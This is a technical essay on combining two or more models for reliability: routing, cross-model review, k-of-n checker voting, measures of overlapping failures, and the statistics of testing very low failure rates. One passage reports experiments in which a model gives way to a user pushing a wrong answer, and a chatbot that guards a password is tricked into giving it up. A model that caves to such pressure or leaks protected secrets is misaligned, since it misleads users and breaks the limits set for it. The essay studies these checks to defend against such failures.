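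The confidence rule did so badly on arithmetic because a rule that corrects many mistakes can still lower accuracy by introducing even more. In an earlier pilot, choosing the most confident model's answer corrected the best model's mistake on 10% of arithmetic questions but replaced its right answer with a wrong one on 13%.

Lu and colleagues tested 21 switches on five benchmarks. Even the best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the either-right rate. The leading methods performed almost equally well, including one that just looks up similar past questions and uses the model that did best on them. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a comparison using 33 models, found that several recent switches, including widely used commercial ones, do not reliably beat a simple baseline.

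A switch faces the same problem as A. To send the right letters to B, it has to recognise from each letter whether A will misread it. If a smudged 7 looks exactly like a clean 1, A reads it as a 1, and the switch can't detect the mistake from the letter. The switch is also a learned model, and it may well fail on the same inputs as A.

Lu and colleagues' results fit this account. Their switches mostly learned which model is strongest overall, and their choices changed little on questions that few models could answer. On those questions, the switches picked a wrong model 5 to 12 times as often as on the rest. Lu and colleagues then increased the number of training questions from 23,000 to 302,000, used a larger network to read them, and trained the whole switch together. Accuracy rose by 1.24 points on average, leaving a gap of more than 13 points. The researchers suggest letting the switch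 see part of each model's attempt, because it may show difficulties that aren't apparent from the question.

A switch can work well when the input reveals which model to use. Cakiroglu and colleagues built a test in which a visible feature of each problem determined which copy did best on it, and a switch then recovered 7.9 of a possible 14.6 points. Similarly, an office whose second reader is trained on foreign mail could use the stamp to decide who reads each letter. If B is trained on an assorted list of A's failures, there may be no such feature.

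### A second model as reviewer

Two reports on the same subject will almost never match word for word, so voting doesn't work for them. Instead, B can check A's report for mistakes.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude and GPT-5.4 then each reviewed them in a new session, without the conversation that produced them.

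| Reviews | Planted errors found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| **One by Claude** | 56 (37.3%) |
| **One by GPT-5.4** | 64 (42.7%) |
| **Two by Claude** | 64 (42.7%) |
| **One by each** | 85 (56.7%) |

Using GPT-5.4 instead of Claude for the second review uncovered 21 more errors. The two models still tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those that Claude missed, and both missed 65. Independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found about 96 errors between them.

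Part of the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 items where every review ran successfully, one review by each model found 82 errors in total and two by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that was not statistically significant. The main comparison also used a favorable run. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better as a reviewer than Claude did reviewing its own work.

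Pooling two lists of findings works like the alarm rule, so false findings add up. Only about 30% of the problems each reviewer reported matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real. Somebody has to read all the findings, and a system that automatically tried to correct every one would probably do a lot of damage.

### Approval by k of n checkers

A single review can be wrong by chance. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol) describes a scheme that asks for several reviews.

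1. A generates an answer.
2. Each of n checkers approves or rejects it separately. They can be copies of one model, provided it runs with some randomness.
3. If at least k approve, the system delivers the answer. Otherwise A generates a new one and the checkers vote again.

Let b be the share of A's answers that are bad, and let p_bad and p_good be the probabilities that a bad or a good answer gets at least k approvals. Then

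**failure rate = b × p_bad / (b × p_bad + (1 − b) × p_good)**

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer, and ended up wrong in 62 of 100 trials. Checkers using the same model approved right answers 73% of the time and wrong ones 21%. With six checkers and a threshold of three, a right answer gets through 95% of the time and a wrong one 11%, so the formula predicts a failure rate of about 15.5%. Watts and Sokol measured 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In another experiment, a chatbot had to protect a password from one particular trick, and failures fell from 22% to 3.2%. Watts and Sokol give the threshold in both experiments as four, but their formula matches their own predictions only with a threshold of three. With four, it would predict failure rates of 3.7% and 0.4%.

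They prove that if **the answer checkers are most likely to approve is acceptable**, adding checkers can make the failure rate as low as anyone likes, and the rate falls exponentially as spending rises. With enough checkers, the share that approves an answer will be close to the probability that any one checker approves it. If that probability is 90% for the best good answer and 70% for the most convincing bad one, a threshold of 80% will eventually stop nearly every bad answer. If the probabilities are reversed, any threshold that stops the bad answer also stops all the good ones.

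Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the condition when the number of possible answers is enormous, but they still extrapolate to a failure rate of one in a trillion, at 109 to 160 times the cost of an unchecked answer. I would not rely on that extrapolation. If one in a thousand of A's answers contains a mistake that convinces every checker, no choice of n and k gets the failure rate below one in a thousand, and a sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing no such mistake. Each experiment also used a single prompt, while over a whole test distribution the condition has to hold on nearly every input. It fails wherever A can't produce a good answer, and a second model that sometimes can would help on those inputs.

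Iyengar reports that at least six of eight AI judges approved a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. A majority vote among judges makes an accepted answer *less* likely to be right if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Suppose each judge has a 90% chance of approving a right answer, an 80% chance of approving the fifth of wrong answers that are convincing, and no chance of approving the rest. Going from one judge to a majority of three then raises the acceptance rate of right answers by 8% and of wrong answers by 12%. Iyengar found this effect with real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

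### Outside checks

Answers to some tasks besides Sudoku can also be checked without relying on a model. Engineers can run a program against tests, and a proof checker can go through a formal proof line by line.

Suppose a check passes every right answer and a random 10% of wrong ones. The system can then choose an answer without predicting which model is better. It delivers A's answer if that passes, tries B's if it doesn't, and refuses if both fail. In the opening test, it would deliver about 28 wrong answers in 10,000, compared with 200 for A alone, and refuse about 73 inputs.

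Real tests miss some bugs, which limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose a model writes a correct program on 20% of its attempts, and the tests pass every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, 20 correct programs and 4 wrong ones pass, so by Iyengar's formula the system can't be right more than 83% of the time on that problem, however many attempts it makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that weaker models more often write programs that pass the ordinary tests but fail more thorough ones. A weak model's tested program can therefore be less reliable than a strong model's untested one, which is a reason to be careful about adding a cheap B.

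Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, measured how much a check helps. Counting every problem that at least one of their ten models solved, the group solved up to 83% more problems than the best model alone. When they could test only a few programs per problem, picking the ones most like the others often meant testing the same common mistake several times. Picking programs that differed from one another solved up to 95% of the problems the whole group could solve, and this also worked with only two models. Variety helps here because a wrong candidate only adds one more run of the tests.

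## Measuring how much two models' failures overlap

How much a second model can help depends on how far its failures overlap with A's, whichever combination rule the system uses. Researchers have several measures of this overlap, which can rank candidates in opposite orders. In the opening test on 10,000 inputs, A fails on 200, B fails on 300 and both fail on 90. Those counts give the following values.

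| Measure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint failure rate** | 0.9% | How often do both models fail? |
| **Complementary rate of B for A** | 55% | When A fails, how often does B succeed? |
| **Complementary rate of A for B** | 70% | When B fails, how often does A succeed? |
| **Disagreement on correctness** | 3.2% | How often is exactly one model right? |
| **Observed over expected joint failures** | 15 | How many times more often do both fail than if failures were independent? |
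| **Correlation, φ** | 0.35 | How closely do the two models' failures go together, if 0 means independence? |
| **Cohen's kappa, κ** | 0.34 | How much of the possible agreement beyond chance do the models reach? |
| **z** | 35 | How far is the overlap from what chance alone would produce? |

The complementary rate comes from Brill and Wu's *Classifier Combination for Improved Lexical Disambiguation* (1998). They compared taggers, which are programs that label each word of a text as a noun, a verb or another part of speech.

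**complementary rate of B for A = 1 − (joint failures / A's failures)**

The share of the first model's errors that the second model gets right depends on which model comes first. The most accurate of Brill and Wu's four taggers made 8,400 errors and the next best made 8,980, with about 5,230 of these on the same words. The next-best tagger was therefore right on 37.7% of the best tagger's errors, while the best tagger was right on 41.7% of the next-best tagger's errors.

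Brill and Wu warn that a high complementary rate doesn't guarantee any gain from combining models. A perfect choice among their four taggers would have removed 55.5% of the best tagger's errors, but their best rule for choosing removed only 10.4%.

### Why raw agreement misleads

A and B get the same result, right or wrong, on 96.8% of the inputs. Two independent models with the same failure rates would match on 95.1%, because both are nearly always right. With these failure rates, agreement can only range from 95%, if the models share no failures and B is an ideal partner for A, to 99%, if B fails wherever A does and is therefore useless as a partner.

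Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

Here kappa is (0.968 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.35. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced this use of kappa, under the name *error consistency*, to find out whether image classifiers and people get the same pictures wrong.

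*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more concrete meaning. If B copies A's result, right or wrong, on some share of inputs and otherwise fails at random, κ is exactly that share when the two models are equally accurate. When their accuracies differ, κ has to be adjusted to give the share. In the opening test, B would have to copy A on 43% of inputs.

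The correlation φ makes a similar correction. With p_A and p_B for the two failure rates,

**φ = (joint failure rate − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))**

The ρ in the copula model described earlier differs from φ because it measures the correlation between hidden scores. At these failure rates, a φ of 0.35 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.75.

### Ceilings on φ and κ

If two models have different failure rates, neither φ nor κ can reach 1, because some of the worse model's failures have to fall on inputs that the better one gets right. If A has the lower failure rate,

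**highest possible φ = √(p_A(1 − p_B) / (p_B(1 − p_A)))**

The ceiling is 0.81 when the failure rates are 2% and 3%, but only 0.29 when they are 2% and 20%. This makes both measures unreliable for choosing a second model, as comparing three candidates for the same A shows.

| Candidate | Its failures | Shared with A | Complementary rate | φ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary B** | 300 | 90 | 55% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
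| **Specialist B** | 1,000 | 10 | 95% | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| **Useless B** | 2,000 | 200 | 0% | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The useless B fails on every input that A fails on, yet φ and κ are both lower for its overlap with A than for the ordinary B's. In the extreme case, where one model makes no errors, Klein and colleagues prove that κ is 0 however many errors the other makes.

φ also has a lower bound. With failure rates of 2% and 3%, it can't fall below −0.025, even if B succeeds on all of A's failures. So B can complement A very well even when φ is only slightly below zero.

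Geirhos and colleagues designed error consistency to show whether two systems work alike, so it makes sense to discount differences in accuracy. An engineer choosing a partner for A, however, needs to know how often B succeeds where A fails, and how often B fails where A succeeds (2.1% for the ordinary B). It is best to publish the four counts in the opening table, since readers can calculate every other measure from them.

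With more than two models, knowing how many failures each pair shares isn't enough to determine how many inputs all the models fail on. For example, if three models each fail on 200 inputs and every pair shares 90 failures, all three could fail together on as many as 90 inputs or on none.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that an estimate based on pairs of models can be far too low for how often all the models fail together. Among 15 models, the average correlation between pairs was 0.46. A copula model with that correlation predicted that all 15 would be wrong on 0.11% of questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3%. Part of the gap is probably because the prediction used the correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results as if it were the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher. Counting the questions that every model gets wrong avoids this problem.

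### A large z with a small loss

If A's 200 failures and B's 300 were scattered at random over the 10,000 inputs, the two models would share 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The observed 90 is 84 more than that, or 35 standard deviations. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* uses this statistic, z, to compare programs written by language models. It also equals

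**z = φ × √(number of inputs − 1)**

A large z is strong evidence that the overlap isn't due to chance, but it's a poor measure of how much the overlap lowers B's success rate on A's failures, because z also grows with the number of test inputs. Suppose testers run a different pair of models on a million inputs. A fails on 20,000, B fails on 30,000, and both fail on 700, compared with the 600 expected if their failures were independent. Then z is 4.2, which is very strong evidence of dependence, but B still succeeds on 96.5% of A's failures, compared with 97% under independence.

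The share of the benefit of independence that the models achieve is a better guide to the practical loss. The same paper calculates this share for majority votes and calls it *redundancy effectiveness*. It can also be calculated for a system that always finds the right answer when either model has it. In the opening test, such a system removes 110 of A's failures. It would remove 194 if the models failed independently, so it achieves 57% of the benefit. In the test on a million inputs, it achieves 99.5%.

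A large z also does not show that the models learned the same mistakes, because the calculation assumes that every input is equally hard. Two postcode readers trained separately would produce a large z simply because some letters are smudged. The researchers analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately to reduce this effect.

### When the same wrong answer matters

All of these measures count two wrong answers as a joint failure, even if the answers differ. That suits a system that must output one of the two answers. If a system takes a vote or acts only when the models agree, it also matters whether the wrong answers match.

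Suppose the inputs are handwritten digits, and A and B give the same wrong digit on 60 of their 90 joint failures. A system that chooses between their answers fails on all 90, while one that answers only when they agree returns a wrong digit on 60. The *agreement when both err* is 60/90, or 67%. It would be about 11% if each model picked at random among the nine wrong digits.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used this measure on two large collections of multiple-choice answers. They considered only questions that both models got wrong, because accurate models agree on most questions by being right. On average, two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection and 42% in the other. Random choice among the wrong options would produce agreement of 33% in the first collection and 12.7% in the second, where most questions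 had ten options.

Random choice underestimates how often two models' wrong answers will match, because nearly every model is prone to picking certain wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* therefore uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question match, and compares each pair of models with that estimate. This correction helps to find pairs that are unusually alike, but it's better to leave it out when predicting how often a vote among models will fail, because an error that every model is prone to still wins the vote.

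Agreement when both err doesn't show how often both err, so two models with a single joint failure could score 100%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both aspects in one measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as κ but calculates the two kinds of agreement differently:

- **Observed agreement** is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For each question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for every option and adding up the products. The result is then averaged over the questions.
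- **Expected agreement** is q_A × q_B + (1 − q_A)(1 − q_B) / (k − 1), where q_A and q_B are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and k is the number of options.

If only the final answers are available, CAPA assigns each one a probability of 1. In the digit example, this gives a CAPA of 0.29. It would be 0.35 if all 90 pairs of wrong answers matched and 0.17 if none did, while κ is 0.34 in every case.

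The version of CAPA that uses probabilities can mislead if the system always outputs each model's most probable answer. Suppose two identical models give 60% to one option and 40% to the other on every yes/no question, and favour the right option on 80% of questions. They always output the same answer and share every failure, but their CAPA is only 0.03. That figure would be reasonable if each model drew its answers at random from those probabilities. If the system uses the top answers, engineers should calculate CAPA from those answers.

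Comparing failures on longer outputs requires a test of whether two wrong answers mean the same thing. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had language models turn descriptions of programming tasks into formal specifications, then counted how many pairs of wrong specifications were logically equivalent. On one set of tasks, 10.1% of these pairs were equivalent when both specifications were in the same formal language, and 5.7% were when they were in different ones.

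For numerical answers, researchers can correlate the sizes of the errors, but a few extreme values can dominate the result. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which had models make rough estimates of quantities, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83. It dropped to between 0.64 and 0.67 when calculated with methods that limit the influence of extreme values.

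### Choosing a partner by the first model's errors

In *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, Kotte (2026) tested whether engineers should choose a second model by its complementary rate. The models were taggers that mark names in news reports, or details such as dates and places in requests to a voice assistant. An output counted as wrong if its marked phrases differed at all from the correct ones.

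Kotte's system always delivers A's labels, and B only helps to decide which outputs go to a person instead. It works as follows:

1. Each model gives every word a probability for each possible label.
2. The system averages the two models' probabilities and finds the word with the smallest gap between the top two labels.
3. It combines this gap with the smallest gap in A's own probabilities to produce a risk score. The smaller the gaps, the riskier the output.
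4. The riskiest outputs go to a person.

A perfect ranking would put every wrong output ahead of every right one. The *gain* from B is the percentage by which B reduces the gap between A's own ranking and a perfect one.

Kotte trained eight types of tagger, each with three random seeds, on three English datasets, which gave 72 first models. Each had eight possible partners, one of its own type with a different seed and one of each other type, making 576 pairings. For each first model, Kotte chose a partner using held-out data, then compared that partner's gain on test data with the gain from the best available partner.

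| How the partner was chosen | Share of the best gain, three datasets | Share of the best gain, new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| **Complementary rate** | 82% | 89% |
| **Gain measured on held-out data** | 82% | 87% |
| **Share of words labelled correctly** | 82% | 77% |
| **Lowest φ** | 75% | 76% |
| **Most disagreement with A** | 71% | 70% |
| **At random** | 70% | 76% |
| **Overall score** | 69% | 74% |
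| **Same type as A, different seed** | 46% | 59% |

Choosing the partner with the best overall score (F1) was no better than choosing at random. F1 combines the share of marked phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the tagger found. Choosing by complementary rate did 13 points better than choosing by F1, with a 95% interval of 1 to 23. This method found the best partner only 22% of the time, but its other picks were usually nearly as good.

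The advantage came mostly from first models that read the whole sentence at once. For first models that read from left to right, the complementary rate and the overall score did about equally well. Always using one particular tagger would have achieved 85%, but nobody could have known in advance which one.

For the replication, Kotte fixed the selection rule, the taggers and the criteria for success before choosing a fourth dataset. Kotte then used a second fixed rule, based only on licence and availability, to pick the dataset, which was a set of restaurant searches. Five types of tagger with three seeds each gave 75 new pairings. The rank correlation between a partner's complementary rate and its gain was 0.40, compared with 0.04 for the overall score, and the selection rule met all three criteria. This is much better evidence than another analysis of the first three datasets would have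 been, but it comes from one dataset, and the interval for the difference between the two correlations (−0.09 to 0.62) includes zero.

**One-sided value.** One model can be a good partner for another without getting as much help in return. On the news reports, a tagger built on Google's Gemma gave a 32-point gain to one built on XLM-R, a smaller and faster model, while XLM-R gave Gemma only 8 points. On all four datasets, pairs in which one model helped the other a lot tended to have a smaller gain in the opposite direction. Measures such as φ, κ and disagreement can't show this difference because they have the same value in both directions.

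The average gain fell from 21.6 to 11.0 points when partners passed on their chosen labels without probabilities. A label alone doesn't show whether B was certain or nearly undecided.

Averaging can also make A's label look safer when B disagrees with it, though this flaw is easy to fix. Suppose A gives a word a 55% probability of being a city and a 45% probability of being a person's name, while B gives 5% and 95%. The averages are 30% and 70%, so the gap between the labels grows from 10 points with A alone to 40, and the output looks safer. But the system still delivers "city", which the averages make unlikely. Kotte's corrected score compares the average probability of the label the system will deliver with the highest average probability among the other labels. The correction increased the gain in 94% of the 576 pairings, by 1.6 points on average, and in 68 of 70 pairings on the new dataset.

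The complementary rate failed when candidates passed on different kinds of output. When Kotte added to the candidates a language model that supplied only labels, choosing by complementary rate achieved 62% of the best gain, compared with 65% for choosing at random. Engineers should therefore compare models that pass on probabilities separately from those that pass on only labels.

Kotte also compared complete systems that answer only the 80% of requests they are most confident about. Here, a pair outputs the label with the highest average probability across its two models, instead of A's label. The table shows how many fewer wrong outputs each system gives per 1,000 requests than XLM-R alone, and its speed as a share of XLM-R's.

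| System | Voice requests: errors avoided | Speed | News reports: errors avoided | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two XLM-R models** | 5.5 | 82% | 4.0 | 84% |
| **XLM-R and Gemma** | 7.4 | 27% | 12.8 | 22% |
| **Gemma alone** | −5.2 | 28% | 12.2 | 22% |

Adding a second model of the same type gave the smallest gain, but on voice requests that pairing avoided about three quarters as many errors as the mixed pair and ran three times as fast. On news reports, replacing XLM-R with Gemma did almost as well as using both. A comparison of candidate partners should therefore include switching to the better model alone.

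Kotte estimates that about 100 labelled errors by A are enough to choose a partner. These taggers were wrong on roughly 10% of their outputs, so finding 100 errors meant labelling about 1,000 outputs. It would take about 5,000 if A failed on 2% of inputs, and about 100,000 if A failed on 0.1%.

### Keeping the count clean

After choosing B from several candidates, engineers need to measure it again on failures of A that they used neither to train it nor to select it. B will look better than it is on failures used for either purpose. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true complementary rate of 55%, and engineers test them on the same 200 failures of A. The best of them will appear to have a rate of about 62%, just by luck.

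**Inputs that are nearly the same should be grouped.** If one mailing produces 30 almost identical letters that both readers misread, the count of shared failures rises by 30, but the testers have learned about only one kind of failure. All the letters from a mailing should go into either the training data or the test data, not both. Exact copies are common even in standard benchmarks. In two of Kotte's datasets, 3.0% and 3.7% of the test texts also appeared in the training data.

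Test conditions should stay the same. In the study of rough estimates, some models' runs used different versions of the prompt. Errors by one model within the same run then had a correlation of up to 0.65. The correlation fell to about zero once the researchers compared each answer with the average for its own run.

**The labels on joint failures should be checked by hand.** If 20 of the 90 joint failures in the opening test are labelling errors, A has 180 true failures and B's complementary rate rises from 55% to 61%. The person checking should read each input before seeing the models' answers.

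Some labels are debatable rather than clearly wrong. Several errors that Kotte's taggers shared looked like annotation choices, such as treating "amazon" as a person in "check any mail from amazon". Wrong labels don't always explain much of the overlap, though. An audit of the rough-estimate questions flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

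Checking the labels of only the joint failures can also bias the result, because it finds only the labelling errors that exaggerate the overlap. If both models give the same wrong answer as the answer key, both are marked correct. Checking a random sample of the inputs that both models apparently got right will show how common this is.

**Testers should report an interval with every measure.** Klein and colleagues recommend calculating it with the *bootstrap*. Testers draw 10,000 inputs at random from the 10,000 they tested, allowing repeats and keeping each input's two results together, and recalculate the measure. They do this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the values. If inputs come in groups, such as mailings, testers should draw whole groups.

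In the opening test, the intervals are about 48% to 62% for the complementary rate and 0.30 to 0.40 for φ. The complementary rate is uncertain despite the 10,000 inputs because it depends on only 200 failures. For κ, Klein and colleagues found intervals about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs, and wider for models that are nearly always right. They also reanalysed popular comparisons of vision models and found that many of the reported differences in error consistency were not statistically significant.

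The bootstrap is unreliable when joint failures are very rare. If testers saw none, every redrawn sample also contains none, and the interval runs from zero to zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact interval for a proportion, avoids this. The comparison of 15 models used it for the 16 out of 480 questions that every model got wrong, a rate of 3.3% with an interval of 1.9% to 5.4%.

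## How much testing a very low failure rate needs

A test without a single failure does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that it gets through n random inputs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the p at which so clean a result would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

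Under the *rule of three*, if n random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Claimed failure rate | Inputs needed with no failures | Inputs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| **One in a thousand** | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| **One in 100,000** | 300,000 | 470,000 |
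| **One in a million** | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| **One in a billion** | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

Testers have to choose the number of inputs beforehand. If they extend the test whenever it goes badly, an unreliable model gets several chances to pass.

A model that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail the test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has a 5% chance of getting through three million inputs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true rate has to be about 28 times lower than the rate the testers want to claim.

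Running a postcode reader on three million letters takes little work, but labelling them takes about 8,300 hours at ten seconds a letter. If the labellers make one mistake in a thousand, a perfect reader will appear to fail about 3,000 times, and somebody has to check each case.

### What independence would save

Testers can run A and B on the same inputs, so they need about 3,000 to show separately, at 95% confidence, that each model fails less than once in a thousand. They need about 3,700 for 95% confidence that both limits hold at once. Multiplying the two limits to claim a rate below one in a million would therefore save nearly all of the three million labels needed to test that claim directly.

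But these tests do not check that the two models fail independently, which multiplying their failure rates requires. Testers can learn how the models' failures overlap only by looking at failures, and a successful test contains none. The 3,000 clean results directly show only that the joint failure rate is below one in a thousand. If A and B both fail on the same one input in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that neither fails in the test, and the testers would then claim a joint failure rate a hundred times too low.

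Much longer tests can mislead in the same way. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, imagine three versions of a program that vote, each failing about once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two or more would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were instead once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing none. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would claim a failure rate over 300 times too low.

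NASA researchers Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence between failures but never establish it at very low failure rates. Joint failures appear in a feasible test only if the system is fairly unreliable, and a result from such a system is weak evidence about a far more reliable one.

### Testing B only on A's failures

The joint failure rate is A's failure rate times B's failure rate on the inputs A gets wrong, so testers might try to save work by running B only on those inputs. Suppose A fails on one in 1,000 inputs, and B succeeds on all 300 of the A failures it is tested on. By the rule of three, B's failure rate on such inputs is below 1%, so the joint failure rate is below about one in 100,000. This calculation is valid even if the two models' failures aren't independent.

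Finding 300 failures by A took about 300,000 labelled inputs, so testing the second model on only those 300 does not reduce the labelling needed.

| | Both models on every input | B only on A's failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled inputs** | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| **Runs of A** | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| **Runs of B** | 300,000 | 300 |
| **Joint failure rate supported** | Below 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |

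The two columns describe the same test. The models can't both fail on an input where A succeeds, so B doesn't need to be run there to count joint failures. Skipping those runs saves a lot if B is slow or is a person, but the test still needs just as many labels. Labelling only the inputs on which A and B disagree would take fewer labels, but it would miss every input on which they give the same wrong answer.

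The shortcut is worthwhile if A's failures turn up without anyone labelling inputs. For example, a sorting office that has used A for years may have kept the letters that came back from the wrong town. But these letters must be a fair sample of A's failures, and B must not have trained on them. The sample may not be fair, because letters that never came back may be harder than the ones that did.

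To support a joint failure rate of one in a million, B would have to succeed on 3,000 of A's failures in a row, which means a complementary rate above 99.9%.

### The limits of testing

Aviation requirements are far stricter than one in a million. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

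Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to failure data from six programs, showing how the failure rate fell with each repair, and extended the trend to the required rate. Finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach that rate would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. When one command and control system was tested, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average.

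They also calculate what a clean test should lead someone to expect if that person starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

**t / (t + s)**

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is a 50:50 chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, and about one chance in a thousand of another million. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million failure-free hours practically has to believe before the test begins that the system will run that long without failing.

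Some systems avoid these limits because they receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli's example system handles ten inputs a second. If it handled one a day, and each test still took a tenth of a second, the test would be expected to last 1.3 years. Many machine-learning models are closer to this second case, so the need for labels limits their testing more than running time does.

### Evidence from outside the tests

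Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers have evidence about a system besides its test results, and they ask how much that evidence is worth.

If a development method has succeeded in all n projects so far, and engineers started with no opinion about it, the next project will succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system misses its target. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure that for software.

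The same difficulty affects claims about two diverse versions. Engineers could measure how often the versions fail together, but that requires the long test they hoped to avoid. They could instead cite low overlap between failures in earlier projects, but they would again be arguing from a track record.

Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of failure, but people and proof programs make mistakes, and a proof applies only to a formal description, which may not match the real world. Combining a good track record with a long test with no failures gives more confidence than either alone, though Littlewood and Strigini don't expect the improvement to be dramatic.

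They don't conclude that the strict targets are foolish. Even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one in 30 years. Very reliable software also exists. According to Littlewood and Rushby, Airbus flight controls have run for an enormous number of hours with apparently no critical failure where the software was diverse. But that evidence was available only after the aircraft had entered service.

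Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* twenty years after the original and found that it still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers now had to ask whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, a limit one hundred times lower than the one for Sizewell B.

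They also corrected readers who credited them with proposing a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. They now thought that good development practice is evidence that software has no faults at all, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. The argument for a possibly perfect channel uses this kind of evidence.

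AI developers have less of this outside evidence than most engineers do. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil engineer, points out that safety engineers usually have years of records and detailed causal models of their plants, while the leading AI companies have benchmarks.

### Redundant sensing in cars

Engineers of self-driving cars have argued most openly for multiplying failure rates to reduce testing. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) made this argument for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and assume that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for a rate of one in a billion per hour takes around a billion hours of driving, or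 30 billion miles. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires three times as much.

For the car's driving decisions, they replace statistics with formal rules about safe distances and right of way. The sensing system can still make mistakes, so they split it into three subsystems that use different technologies. Each classifies the situation as dangerous or not, and the system uses the majority result. A *miss* is a danger that the system overlooks. A *ghost* is a danger it reports that isn't there, which can cause a crash by making the car brake hard for no reason.

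The calculation has three steps.

1. Assume that any two subsystems make the same type of mistake together at most c times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent. If each subsystem makes each type of mistake with probability p, two of them make it together with probability at most cp².
2. The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is at most 3cp².
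3. The same holds for ghosts, so the probability of either mistake is at most **6cp²**.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that roughly 100,000 examples are enough, instead of a billion, if each subsystem is tested separately. Their assumption is weaker than independence because c can be larger than 1, and the amount of data needed grows only with the square root of c.

| Value of c | Each subsystem may err once in | Hours of data without a mistake, 95% confidence |
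|---|---|---|
| **1 (independence)** | 77,000 hours | 230,000 |
| **15 (as in the opening test)** | 300,000 hours | 900,000 |
| **10,000** | 7.7 million hours | 23 million |
| **No assumption** | – | 3 billion |

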